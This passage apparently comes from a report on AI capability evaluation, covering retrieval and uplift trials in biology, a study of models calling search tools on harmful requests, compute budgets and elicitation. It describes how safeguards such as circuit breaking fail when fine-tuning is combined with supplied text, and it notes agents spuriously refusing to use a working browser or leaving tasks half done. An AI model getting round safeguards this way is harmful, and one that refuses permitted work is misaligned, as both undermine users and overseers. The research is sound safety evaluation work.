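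Search can also lower a score. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, ChatGPT agent scored 91.4% and o3 with browsing scored 95.4%. OpenAI checked by hand and found cases where the agent's more thorough research had turned up possible errors in the answer key.

### Models that never learned the material

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested how much protection lacking dangerous knowledge gives once the model can read documents. They removed text about hazardous biology from the training data and then trained models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters.

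The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words. The strong version discarded all of them, which removed 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.4% from a shorter final stage. In a weaker version, a second program reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage and kept those it classified as harmless, so only about 5% of that stage's documents were removed.

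Without documents, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did no better than chance on a version of the WMDP biology questions in which the model could not compare the answer options. The original version is a weaker test, because always picking the longest option scores 46%. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge. They also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge through further training on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text.

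To test the models with documents, O'Brien and colleagues took the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. Each question had to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. When the abstract was in the input, the filtered models performed well, as did the unfiltered model. The filtered models lacked knowledge, and supplying the text made up for most of that gap on these questions.

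This is close to the easiest possible test of using a document, because each passage contained the answer and the question was written so that anyone could spot it. Someone carrying out a long project would have to find the right papers, notice where they conflict and fill in what they leave out, and background knowledge helps with all three. The result therefore shows that a filtered model can still find an answer in a passage it is given, but it doesn't show that a filtered model with a search engine is as capable as an unfiltered one.

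O'Brien and colleagues also tried circuit breaking, a form of further training that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text. Filtered models trained this way resisted answering even when given the abstract. But all of the defences failed when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. A test without documents can therefore badly understate what a user could get from a model with public weights. A company that keeps its weights secure could benefit from the same weakness by connecting a filtered model to a specialist database only for users it trusts.

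### The search engine as a baseline

O'Brien and colleagues raise an objection to their own worry. If a model can find hazardous information with a search tool, a person could use the same tool without the model, so the model may add little. For risk assessment, then, the gain from giving the model a search engine is the wrong quantity. What matters is the gain from giving the model to a person who already has a search engine. Researchers call this uplift, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes as the change in human capability or performance that results from access to AI:

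uplift = success rate with search and the model − success rate with search alone

A model can produce expert-level text and still provide no uplift by this measure. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 527 non-experts that Amazon and a partner firm ran before a model's release. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Participants wrote plans for an attack in a fictional scenario, and experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model. One group had only a search engine, another had the model from the start, and a third used a search engine on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second.

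Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised ones. Only the radiological plans met that standard. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level 69% of the time in the chemical domain and 19% of the time in biology, but neither domain showed material uplift. After Amazon added safeguards, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a retest.

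In the comparison for revised plans, no group spent a second day revising with only a search engine, so an improvement on the second day could come from the extra time rather than the model. Requiring an effect in both comparisons reduces this problem, because the comparison for new plans does not share it. A more basic limitation is that experts judged the plans on paper, and nobody carried them out.

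### What happened when novices did the work

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran their test in a laboratory. At the research organisation Active Site, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together represent the skills needed to produce a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without language models and 77 to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with the developers' safety filters turned off.

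The main measure was whether people completed all three core tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) did, as did five without (6.6%), so there was no sign that models helped on this measure. But so few people finished that the trial could not rule out a moderate effect. The largest difference on a single task was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). People with models also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that access to models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

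*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a reanalysis of this trial by SecureBio and the research institute RAND, weakens the interpretation that laboratory work depends on manual skill that text cannot teach. It examines a task that began with choosing the right materials, which participants could do entirely by analysis on a computer before any laboratory work. The original study recorded 56 people in the model group as choosing correctly, but many of them had ordered several candidates, only some of which were right. According to their notebooks, only 29 used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt.

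Twelve people succeeded at this task, which is 21% of all 56 but 41% of the 29 who chose correctly, so manual skill may have been a smaller obstacle than it first appeared. Wrong advice from the models was part of the problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes. The 41% may overstate how well others would have done the manual work, since the people who chose correctly could also have been more careful workers. But the trial's result clearly applies to the models of mid-2025 and should not reassure anyone about later ones.

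The uplift was much larger on tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to over 17% with several language models. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose about 3.5-fold.

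The one exception among the eight was a long virology task. It resembles the condition with documents supplied, because the researchers gave every participant the key published paper. The group without models scored 0.58 and the group with models scored 0.53, not a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models had much less to contribute because the paper removed the need to search the literature. That would fit SecureBio's finding about ChatGPT agent. But this is only one task, the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions to participants, and some models refused to help.

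The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 0.49 alone, while assisted novices averaged 0.25. A trial with human participants therefore measures both what the model can do and how well the participants use it, and users with more practice might get more from it.

Averaging the results of these trials would be a mistake. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, warns against comparing uplift estimates across written tests, computer analyses and laboratory work, and recommends separate results for users with different levels of expertise. A trained group may gain relatively little from a model, but even a small gain could matter more because of the group's expertise.

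The baseline is also changing, because Google now places AI summaries above its search results. Zhang and colleagues had to tell their control group to avoid these summaries. Another option is to compare a new model with one that people can already use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which ten novices used the new model Beam and ten used an existing one, Kimi K3. The Kimi group scored 6.6 on average and the Beam group 0.4, though one outlier affected the result and the difference was not statistically significant.

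That design addresses whether releasing Beam adds to the risk from models already available. It cannot show how either model compares with a search engine, because no group worked without a model. The report still concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, which does not follow from the comparison.

### Whether the model searches at all

A search tool adds nothing if the model does not call it, and safety training affects whether it does. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) introduced a test of this, called ADMIT, in *Before Retrieval Begins*. They gave models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant web page and a tool that could fetch it. For comparison, they asked the same models to summarise the same pages.

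Seven small models with public weights fetched the page for 8–90% of the harmful requests and at least 95% of the summaries. Three commercial models fetched it for 21–44% of the harmful requests and 93–99% of the summaries. So the models could use the tool, and the lower rates for harmful requests came from what the user had asked for.

To find out which parts of a request affected the call rate, Nawal and colleagues split 147 of the requests into three components. For example, a request might name a controlled substance (the topic), ask how to produce it (the requested operation) and ask for the answer step by step (the specificity). They made eight versions of each request by keeping each component or replacing it with something neutral. They measured the effect of the requested operation as the average difference in call rate between versions that differed only in whether the operation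 was original or neutral.

Across the seven models, neutralising the operation (what the user wanted done) changed the call rate by 19 percentage points, compared with 8 for the topic and 7 for the specificity. When Nawal and colleagues kept the harmful topic but asked for something protective or educational, six of the seven models fetched the page almost every time.

The 19 points is an average across models whose results varied widely, from 40 points for Llama-3.2-3B to 6 points in the opposite direction for Mistral-7B. Swapping the operation also changes the wording of a request and sometimes makes it less natural, so Nawal and colleagues do not attribute the 19 points to harmful intent alone.

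A model that doesn't search may still give a harmful answer from memory. ADMIT therefore adds up both routes:

P(harm) = P(call) × P(harm | call) + P(no call) × P(harm | no call)

Llama-3.1-8B fetched the page for 70.3% of the harmful requests and gave a harmful answer in 60.1% of those cases. It gave no harmful answers when it did not fetch the page, so its overall rate of harmful answers was 0.703 × 0.601, or about 42%. Mistral-7B had a higher overall rate, 67%, even though it fetched the page for only 7.8% of the requests, because it also answered harmfully in 64.5% of the cases where it did not fetch the page.

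On average, 74.5% of the answers after a call were harmful. This does not show that reading the page caused the harm, because a model that is willing to fetch a page for a request is probably more willing to answer it too. Nawal and colleagues cite earlier studies of the causal question, which found that access to retrieval can increase harmful answers and that even ordinary, relevant pages can weaken a model's safeguards.

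A written refusal is poor evidence that the model did not search. In 33.6% of the harmful calls, the model also refused in words in the same turn. Nawal and colleagues then trained each model to refuse harmful requests in plain text, without any examples of tool use. In three models, this cut harmful calls by 20 to 62 points and barely changed harmless ones. Of the other four, one fetched pages for only 81% of the harmless requests, two stopped calling the tool for harmless requests, and one produced garbled calls.

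Nawal and colleagues used small models and trained each only once, but the same effect could distort a comparison of scores with and without search. If safety training has made a model less likely to call its tools, its score with live search will fall, and the drop will look like a failure to find the right documents. An evaluator can check for this by recording how often the model searched and by repeating the test with a helpful-only version.

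## How does the computing budget change the result?

When tested with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Mythos Preview could use up to 3 million tokens per question. Its score might have been lower with a limit of 50,000 tokens, and would probably have been higher if the evaluator had let it try every question ten times and counted the best answer.

An evaluator can spend a larger computing budget in two basic ways, on one long run or on many separate runs. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied both, and its *More compute, more capability* calls them serial and parallel. During a long run, the agent can explore, notice a mistake and go back. With separate runs, each attempt starts with no record of the others, and the evaluator counts the task as solved if any attempt succeeds.

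### The chance that at least one run succeeds

Suppose an agent succeeds in 5% of its runs at a task. The chance that 20 runs all fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%.

The calculation requires the runs to be independent and equally likely to succeed. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) states this assumption and makes it only for repeated runs of the same task. The calculation doesn't work with a success rate averaged over different tasks. If an agent has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, it will solve about 64 of them with 20 runs at each. If it always solves 5 of the tasks and never solves the other 95, its average success rate is also 5%, but it will still solve only 5 with 20 runs at each.

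In practice, the evaluator doesn't know the 5% and has to estimate the result from a limited number of runs. If c of n runs at a task succeeded, the standard estimate of the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. With 10 runs, 3 successes and k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five runs, and 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. Using the observed 30% success rate in the first calculation instead gives 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. On average, this shortcut gives an estimate that is too low, while the pass@k formula gives the correct value.

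A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can tell which of the k runs succeeded. A programmer with a good set of tests can easily find a successful run, but a patient given ten different diagnoses can't tell which one is correct.

### Seven benchmarks with very large budgets

The AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models on five benchmarks with far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. The models were Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, released between May 2025 and March 2026. The benchmarks were:

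- TerminalBench 2.0, which consists of tasks on a command line.
- SWE-Bench Pro, which asks for changes to real software projects.
- FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.
- HealthBench Hard, which grades medical answers against criteria written by physicians.
- Humanity's Last Exam, without its multiple-choice questions, which an agent with many attempts could simply guess.

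They also reused AISI's results from two cybersecurity tests. One is a suite of 71 security puzzles, which ten models had attempted. The other, The Last Ones, is a single simulated attack on a company network, which five models had attempted.

Every model used the same simple ReAct scaffold, with three changes. The token budget rose to between 5 and 30 million per run on the main benchmarks, 50 million on the puzzles and 100 million on The Last Ones. When a run's text exceeded 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older part with a summary so the run could continue. The model could also submit up to 999 answers per run. To avoid paying for repetition, a second model stopped the run if three or more submissions in a row were effectively the same.

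McFadyen and colleagues ran each main benchmark with and without feedback, with five runs per task in each condition. Without feedback, the agent was told only that its answer had been saved. With feedback, it was told whether the answer was right or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned, and the run ended at the first fully correct answer.

### Reading a cumulative curve

These runs produce a curve of scores, one for every budget up to the cap. Let sᵢ be the final score of run i (1 for success and 0 for failure on most of the benchmarks) and κᵢ the number of tokens the agent had used when it first reached that score. The run counts as zero until then and as sᵢ from then on. The curve is the average over all N runs:

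S(t) = (1/N) × (sum of sᵢ over all runs with κᵢ ≤ t)

Suppose three of four runs succeed, after 0.5 million, 3 million and 8 million tokens, and the fourth never does. The success rate is 25% at 1 million tokens, 50% at 5 million and 75% at 10 million. It can't fall as the budget grows, because a run still counts as a success even if the agent later replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

Evaluators can read the result at a lower budget from a longer run, which takes little extra computing. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) recommends this method because it compares each run with itself instead of with an unrelated run. The method assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under the lower cap, but an agent that knows it has few tokens left might skip checking its work and submit earlier.

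To see whether a curve is still rising when the budget ends, McFadyen and colleagues calculate its slope over the last doubling:

slope at the cap = (S(cap) − S(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

The slope is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If the score is 60% at 5 million tokens and 63% at 10 million, the slope is 3/log₁₀(2), or about 10. A curve is treated as having levelled off if the slope is below 1, meaning the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points.

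By this rule, all six models were still improving at the cap on TerminalBench, and so were all ten on the security puzzles. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within 16,000 tokens. The other benchmarks gave mixed results. But the threshold is very strict for such small samples. FrontierMath had 12 problems, each run five times per condition, so one late success adds 1.7 points, enough for the curve to count as rising.

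A curve can also flatten before the model has reached its limit. Without feedback, at least 92% of the runs on every main benchmark except TerminalBench ended because the agent kept repeating an answer, and few used up their tokens. A scaffold that pushed the model towards a different approach might have got more out of the same budget.

### How much the larger budgets added

The table shows the average gain from raising the budget from the highest level that evaluators typically use to the level in the study. The last column is that gain divided by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

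| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

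The two large gains are imprecise. McFadyen and colleagues give margins of ±11.0 points for FrontierMath and ±10.4 for Humanity's Last Exam, almost as large as the gains. The 11.7-point gain on FrontierMath amounts to less than one and a half problems.

The study raised the budget for TerminalBench by only 37%, but over that range the score rose almost as steeply as on FrontierMath. This is why TerminalBench looks nearly insensitive to budget in the fifth column but not in the sixth. HealthBench gained almost nothing from 600 times as many tokens.

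This also explains an apparent conflict with AISI's later summary of the same research, which reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 to 10 million tokens. The summary starts from 1 million tokens, while the paper starts from 7.3 million for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro, and most of the improvement happens below those levels. (The summary doesn't specify whether the 25% is in percentage points or relative to the starting score.)

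The fairer starting point depends on how people run the benchmark. TerminalBench sets a time limit for each task, and 7.3 million tokens corresponds to the longest limit, 3.3 hours. The median limit is 15 minutes, and the shortest corresponds to about 1 million tokens. So a published TerminalBench score may well have room to rise by more than the 1.3 points. For SWE-Bench Pro, the equivalent range is from about 0.5 million tokens (a 50-turn limit) to 16 million (a 250-turn limit). Readers who don't know the limit can't tell how much a score might rise, and 42 of the 61 sources McFadyen and colleagues surveyed did not disclose a token limit.

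### Longer tasks need more tokens

Why do some curves keep rising for so long? AISI compared the time a skilled human would need for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve it. The comparison covered 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's own security puzzles. The tokens needed rose roughly as a power of the human time:

tokens needed ≈ a × (human time)ᵇ, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

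A task that takes a human twice as long needs twice as many tokens if b is 1, and about 1.6 times as many if b is 0.7. AISI also gives a rule of thumb that a one-minute task needs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. These figures rise faster than the formula allows, since a 40-hour week is only 40 times as long as an hour but is given roughly 1,000 times as many tokens, so they are useful only as very rough orders of magnitude.

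A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and each increase lets agents complete a few more. Individual tasks vary a lot around the trend, and AISI has tested it only for software and cybersecurity. The fit also leaves out every task that no agent has solved, because such a task has no token count.

The computing budget has a large effect on results in cybersecurity. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by AISI and the security company Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Progress in the field also looks faster with a larger budget. AISI's trend for recent models is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens per task than at 2.5 million.

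The Last Ones is a simulated network attack with 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Mythos Preview was the first to complete all the steps, in 3 of 10 runs with up to 100 million tokens each, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, and was still improving at the 100-million-token cap. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 runs, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, and McFadyen and colleagues found that this version's progress levelled off before the cap. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-defended network.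 But by December 2026, two newer models had solved a harder simulation with stronger security controls in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

Software benchmarks have the largest budgets. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes a benchmark, built with METR, in which an agent must rebuild one of 25 existing programs without seeing its source code. A single run on one of the largest tasks took 19 days and cost $2,600, while many other software benchmarks limit spending to about $1–10 per task. The original study allowed 1 billion tokens per run for all but the largest programs, and the current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days.

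Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2–17 weeks. The new version passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, but the benchmark requires all of them, so it failed. The models have probably seen the original programs in training, since the source code is public. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others that they had memorised. Epoch AI thinks memorisation does not explain most of the results but can't rule out that it helped.

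### What the extra tokens cost

At 50 million tokens, AISI's cyber runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, but repeating them across many tasks and models is expensive. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a program that stops repeating a task once the estimate of the success rate is precise enough. In tests on public benchmarks, it made 57–97% of the planned runs unnecessary. It requires more data when successes are very rare, because a single success may then be the most important result.

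Irregular proposes choosing the budget by the cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed. In an invented example, a run with a small budget costs $4 and succeeds 2% of the time, so each success costs $200. With a medium budget, a run costs $10 and succeeds 10% of the time, so each success costs $100. With a large budget, a run costs $18 and succeeds 12% of the time, which raises the cost per success to $150 because many of the extra tokens go into runs that were already bound to fail.

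The medium budget is the best value, so a company that wants the task done many times would choose it. The large budget is better for finding out the most a model can do, because the model solves the task more often with it. An attacker who needs to succeed only once may not care about the price.

Extra tokens sometimes barely improve the result. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents tasked with improving other models through further training. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition and the hardest benchmark used, about 14 million more tokens led to one more solved problem, which could easily be chance. The agents had settled on a strategy early and used the rest of the budget to refine it. *Beyond Success Rate* found that, on a benchmark of offensive security tasks, success rose with spending. On a defensive benchmark, the most expensive runs were not necessarily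 the best, and Claude Opus 4.8 got the top score at relatively low cost.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, found in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that models from every period it examined eventually levelled off in performance as they used more compute. The paper estimates that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 25 times as much compute when the model is used. A bigger computing budget can therefore partly make up for a weaker model.

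### One long run or ten short ones

An evaluator with a fixed token budget can use it all on one run or divide it equally among ten. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two approaches at each benchmark's full budget and found the point where ten runs began to do better.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten shorter runs | Ten runs do better from about |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | 23,000 tokens in total |
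| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23–30 million |

A computing budget can be split across ten attempts at a question from Humanity's Last Exam, because each attempt is short. On a software task, an agent may need a million tokens just to find the problem, so ten runs with a tenth of the budget each may all stop before solving it.

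On HealthBench, part of the 28-point gain may come from noise in the grading. A language model graded the answers, and when McFadyen and colleagues checked it against two stronger models, its scores were too high by more than 0.2 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for 17% of the answers and too low by more than 0.2 for 18%. They argue that these errors cancel out on average, but a task counted as solved if any of the ten runs passed a threshold, and a score that is too high is much more likely to occur at least once in ten runs than in a single run. This problem hardly affects Humanity's Last Exam, where the grader accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers.

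Newer models gained less from separate runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long run.

*Interaction Scaling* (2026) found a much larger advantage for one long run over separate attempts. It tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard coding tasks with very small token budgets. With 1,000 tokens, separate attempts solved 80% of the tasks, and a single run that repeatedly tried its code and revised it solved 58%. With 5,000 tokens, the separate attempts still solved only about 78%, while the single run solved 93%, and with 20,000 it solved nearly all of them. The separate attempts kept failing at the same few tasks, and the model got past them only when it could see the results of running its code. The test covered only one model and 15 tasks, but it shows why which approach works better depends on what an agent can learn during a run.

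### What improved from one generation to the next

If a newer model scores higher at a given budget, it may be solving new tasks, solving the old ones more often or solving them with fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately:

- Reach is the share of tasks that the model solved in at least two runs, which excludes a single lucky success.
- Reliability is the share of runs that succeed, counting only the tasks within the model's reach.
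- Efficiency is the number of tokens the model writes before it solves such a task.

They then fitted a line for each measure against the models' release dates. The table shows the resulting estimates of the change from the oldest to the newest model on each benchmark, for a task of average difficulty.

| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | no clear change |
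| Security puzzles | +49 | +22 | −75% |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | no clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | −19% |

Reach improved on all six benchmarks, reliability on five and efficiency on four. On the security puzzles, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, the gains in reach and reliability came mostly from the harder tasks. The FrontierMath figures are based on only 12 problems.

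Efficiency is harder to compare, because a newer model also solves harder tasks, which tend to need more tokens. When McFadyen and colleagues looked only at tasks that every model could solve, they still found token savings on the same four benchmarks as before, though the savings on the security puzzles shrank from 75% to about 60%.

A test with a small computing budget can miss much of what a new model adds, because the tasks it newly solves are often hard ones that need a long run. However, AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, even though their averages are higher.

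### Does telling the agent whether it is right inflate the score?

If an agent is told after every submission whether it was right, it can keep guessing until it succeeds. Few users have an answer key, so a score obtained this way could greatly exaggerate what the model can do for them.

Larger budgets helped much more with feedback than without it on one benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, where they added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. On FrontierMath they added 11.9 points with feedback and 11.4 without, and on the other three benchmarks the two gains differed by less than half a point. So most of the gains from larger budgets do not depend on feedback.

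Feedback had more effect on how much the agent gained by resubmitting. The table shows the increase from the first submission to the best result in the run.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback (points) | Gain with feedback (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |

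In a statistical test of whether a run eventually succeeded, feedback made a clear difference only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro.

The scoring was also lenient for runs without feedback. A run earned credit if any submission was right, even if the agent later abandoned that answer, but a real user would not know which answer to take. On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting again without feedback added 9.3 points, about as much as the whole gain from the larger budget, so much of that gain may come from more guesses.

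McFadyen and colleagues therefore also scored these runs by a single submission, either the first or the last. Success rates fell on most of the benchmarks, and most of all on HealthBench, where the models often found a good answer and then made it worse. On SWE-Bench Pro, the models stayed with a correct solution once they had it, so counting only the last submission did not lower their score. The 12.7 points there come from real self-correction, which would benefit a user. The findings about long and separate runs held under all three ways of scoring. In a small pilot, a language model that picked the best submission recovered much of the lost score on some benchmarks.

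AISI ran both of its cyber tests only with feedback, so there is no comparison with and without feedback for the results that matter most for security. The feedback is arguably realistic, because someone who directs an agent at a computer system can usually see whether the agent got what they wanted without an answer key.

Software work often comes with ways to check the result. In MirrorCode, an agent rebuilding a program can run the original, compare its output with that of its own version, and check its work against a set of visible tests. A programmer rebuilding an old system could do the same. Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests on average and counts a task as solved only if the new program passes every test, including the hidden ones, so an agent that only memorised the outputs for the visible tests would fail.

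SWE-Bench Pro is a less clear case, because the feedback comes from tests that the agent can't see, and a developer who reports a new bug may not have written tests for it yet. For Humanity's Last Exam, the score with feedback has little relevance to ordinary use, because a user who could tell the agent whether its answer was right would not need to ask the question.

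## How do evaluators bring out the most a model can do?

A generous token budget helps little if a model refuses the task, lacks the right software or misreads the instructions. Evaluators have to find and remove these obstacles, and two organisations have written down how they do it. The AI Security Institute's protocol is a checklist for its own researchers, meant to make experiments by different teams reproducible and comparable. METR's guidelines have a narrower goal, which is to get one score, on tasks the evaluators have not practised on, that represents what the model could do after a plausible amount of further work.

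### Whose use the test should represent

The evaluator first decides whose use of the model to imitate. This choice determines which tools and training to allow, and whether to leave the developer's safeguards on, as an ordinary customer would, or try to get past them, as a skilled criminal might.

Evaluators do not always try to get the highest possible score from a model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, has issued guidance for outside evaluators. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells them to bring out capabilities to the level relevant to what they want to measure.

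METR gives another reason to work hard at elicitation. Outsiders may suspect that a developer has adjusted its model to fail a test's particular tasks while leaving most of the underlying ability intact. Such an adjustment is harder to hide when evaluators actively try to bring the ability out.

Evaluators also have to set a budget for each task. In an example protocol for testing whether models could cause harm autonomously, METR (2024) recommends a computing budget of at least twice the cost of paying a person to do the task. If the task takes an engineer eight hours at $100 an hour, the agent gets at least $1,600 of computing, far more than the $1–10 per task that many software benchmarks allow. METR designed the whole evaluation for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month.

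### A baseline and separate sets of tasks

Evaluators first measure the model in a simple, fixed set-up, because without this baseline they can't tell what later changes added. The AI Security Institute also asks its researchers to choose a specific type of analysis and run a small pilot.

The pilot can reveal problems unrelated to the model's ability. The International Network suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores, because the company hosting the model may be running a degraded version, such as one with heavily compressed weights. METR recommends running a familiar model such as GPT-4 through the entire procedure to check whether it gets the expected score.

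The International Network recommends dividing the tasks into three sets that do not overlap:

- An exploratory set of two to five tasks, which the evaluators use to try things out by hand.
- A tuning set, typically 70–80% of the tasks, on which they compare prompts and settings.
- An evaluation set, typically 20–30% of the tasks, which they do not look at until the tuning is finished.

METR has two main sets of tasks, one for development and one for testing. It suggests adding practice tasks so that evaluators don't fit the agent too closely to the development set. In its own collection, the public tasks are for development and the unpublished ones are for testing.

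The International Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and they work badly for small benchmarks. If a benchmark has 100 tasks, the evaluation set might contain 22. A score of 50% on 22 tasks has a standard error of nearly 11 points, so the true success rate could easily be 35% or 65%. A benchmark with thousands of tasks avoids this problem because a small fraction is enough for tuning and the rest can be used for evaluation.

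### Why tuning on the test tasks overstates capability

Keeping training data apart from test data is perhaps the most important rule in machine learning, according to *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*. The International Network says breaking the equivalent rule in elicitation is one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

When an evaluator tries many prompts, the best score is partly luck. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on 100 tasks, and the agent has a 50% chance of success at each task whichever prompt it gets. The scores will vary around 50% with a standard error of 5 points, and the best of the 20 will, on average, be about 59%. Reporting that score would overstate the agent's success rate by about 9 points, since the same prompt would score about 50% on new tasks. With 100 prompts, the best score would be about 62% on average.

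Changes to an agent's setup can also contain help with particular tasks. Suppose an agent keeps failing one task because it overlooks a hidden folder. Adding "check for hidden folders" to the prompt fixes that task and might occasionally help with others. After thirty such additions, the prompt is close to a guide to the test, and a user with a new task has no such guide.

METR therefore treats a much higher score on the development set than on the test set as a warning sign, especially if the agent fails in different ways on the two. It recommends also testing an agent that is less closely fitted to the development tasks, because overfitted instructions can get in the way on new tasks and make the final score too low. In its own experiment on how much such improvements add, METR (2024) used only tasks it had not used for agent development or training.

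### Reading transcripts and repairing failures

UK AISI points out that a pass rate shows how often an agent fails but not why. Evaluators therefore read the transcripts of failed runs and use METR's three categories (spurious failures, real failures and tradeoffs) to decide what to do about each failure.

A bad habit counts as spurious only if it recurs in the same direction and an attentive person could spot and correct it without knowing the subject. A little training could fix a model's habit of always assuming that its tasks are easier than they are, but a model that sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens an approach will take has a real limitation. An agent also fails spuriously when it has a working browser but replies that, as a language model, it can't use the internet, when it does half the job and suggests that someone else finish it, or when it waits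 for an approval that nobody is there to give.

The evaluators fix the most important causes of failure on the development tasks, run the agent again and repeat. METR lets them stop once they have dealt with every spurious failure and every major type of failure, or once they have fixed the top five causes but new types keep appearing.

The AI Security Institute's checklist also covers detecting and fixing what it calls egregious failures. But it has no rules like METR's for sorting them, and it describes the more intuitive parts of elicitation as norms that are still developing.

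### Better tools, prompts and ways of choosing an answer

METR requires, at minimum, a scaffold that lets the model reason step by step, use a command line and continue with tasks too long to fit in its input. Evaluators should use whichever version of the agent performs best. METR also requires basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools. The AI Security Institute's list of example techniques includes prompts, tools, scaffolds and groups of models, but no further training.

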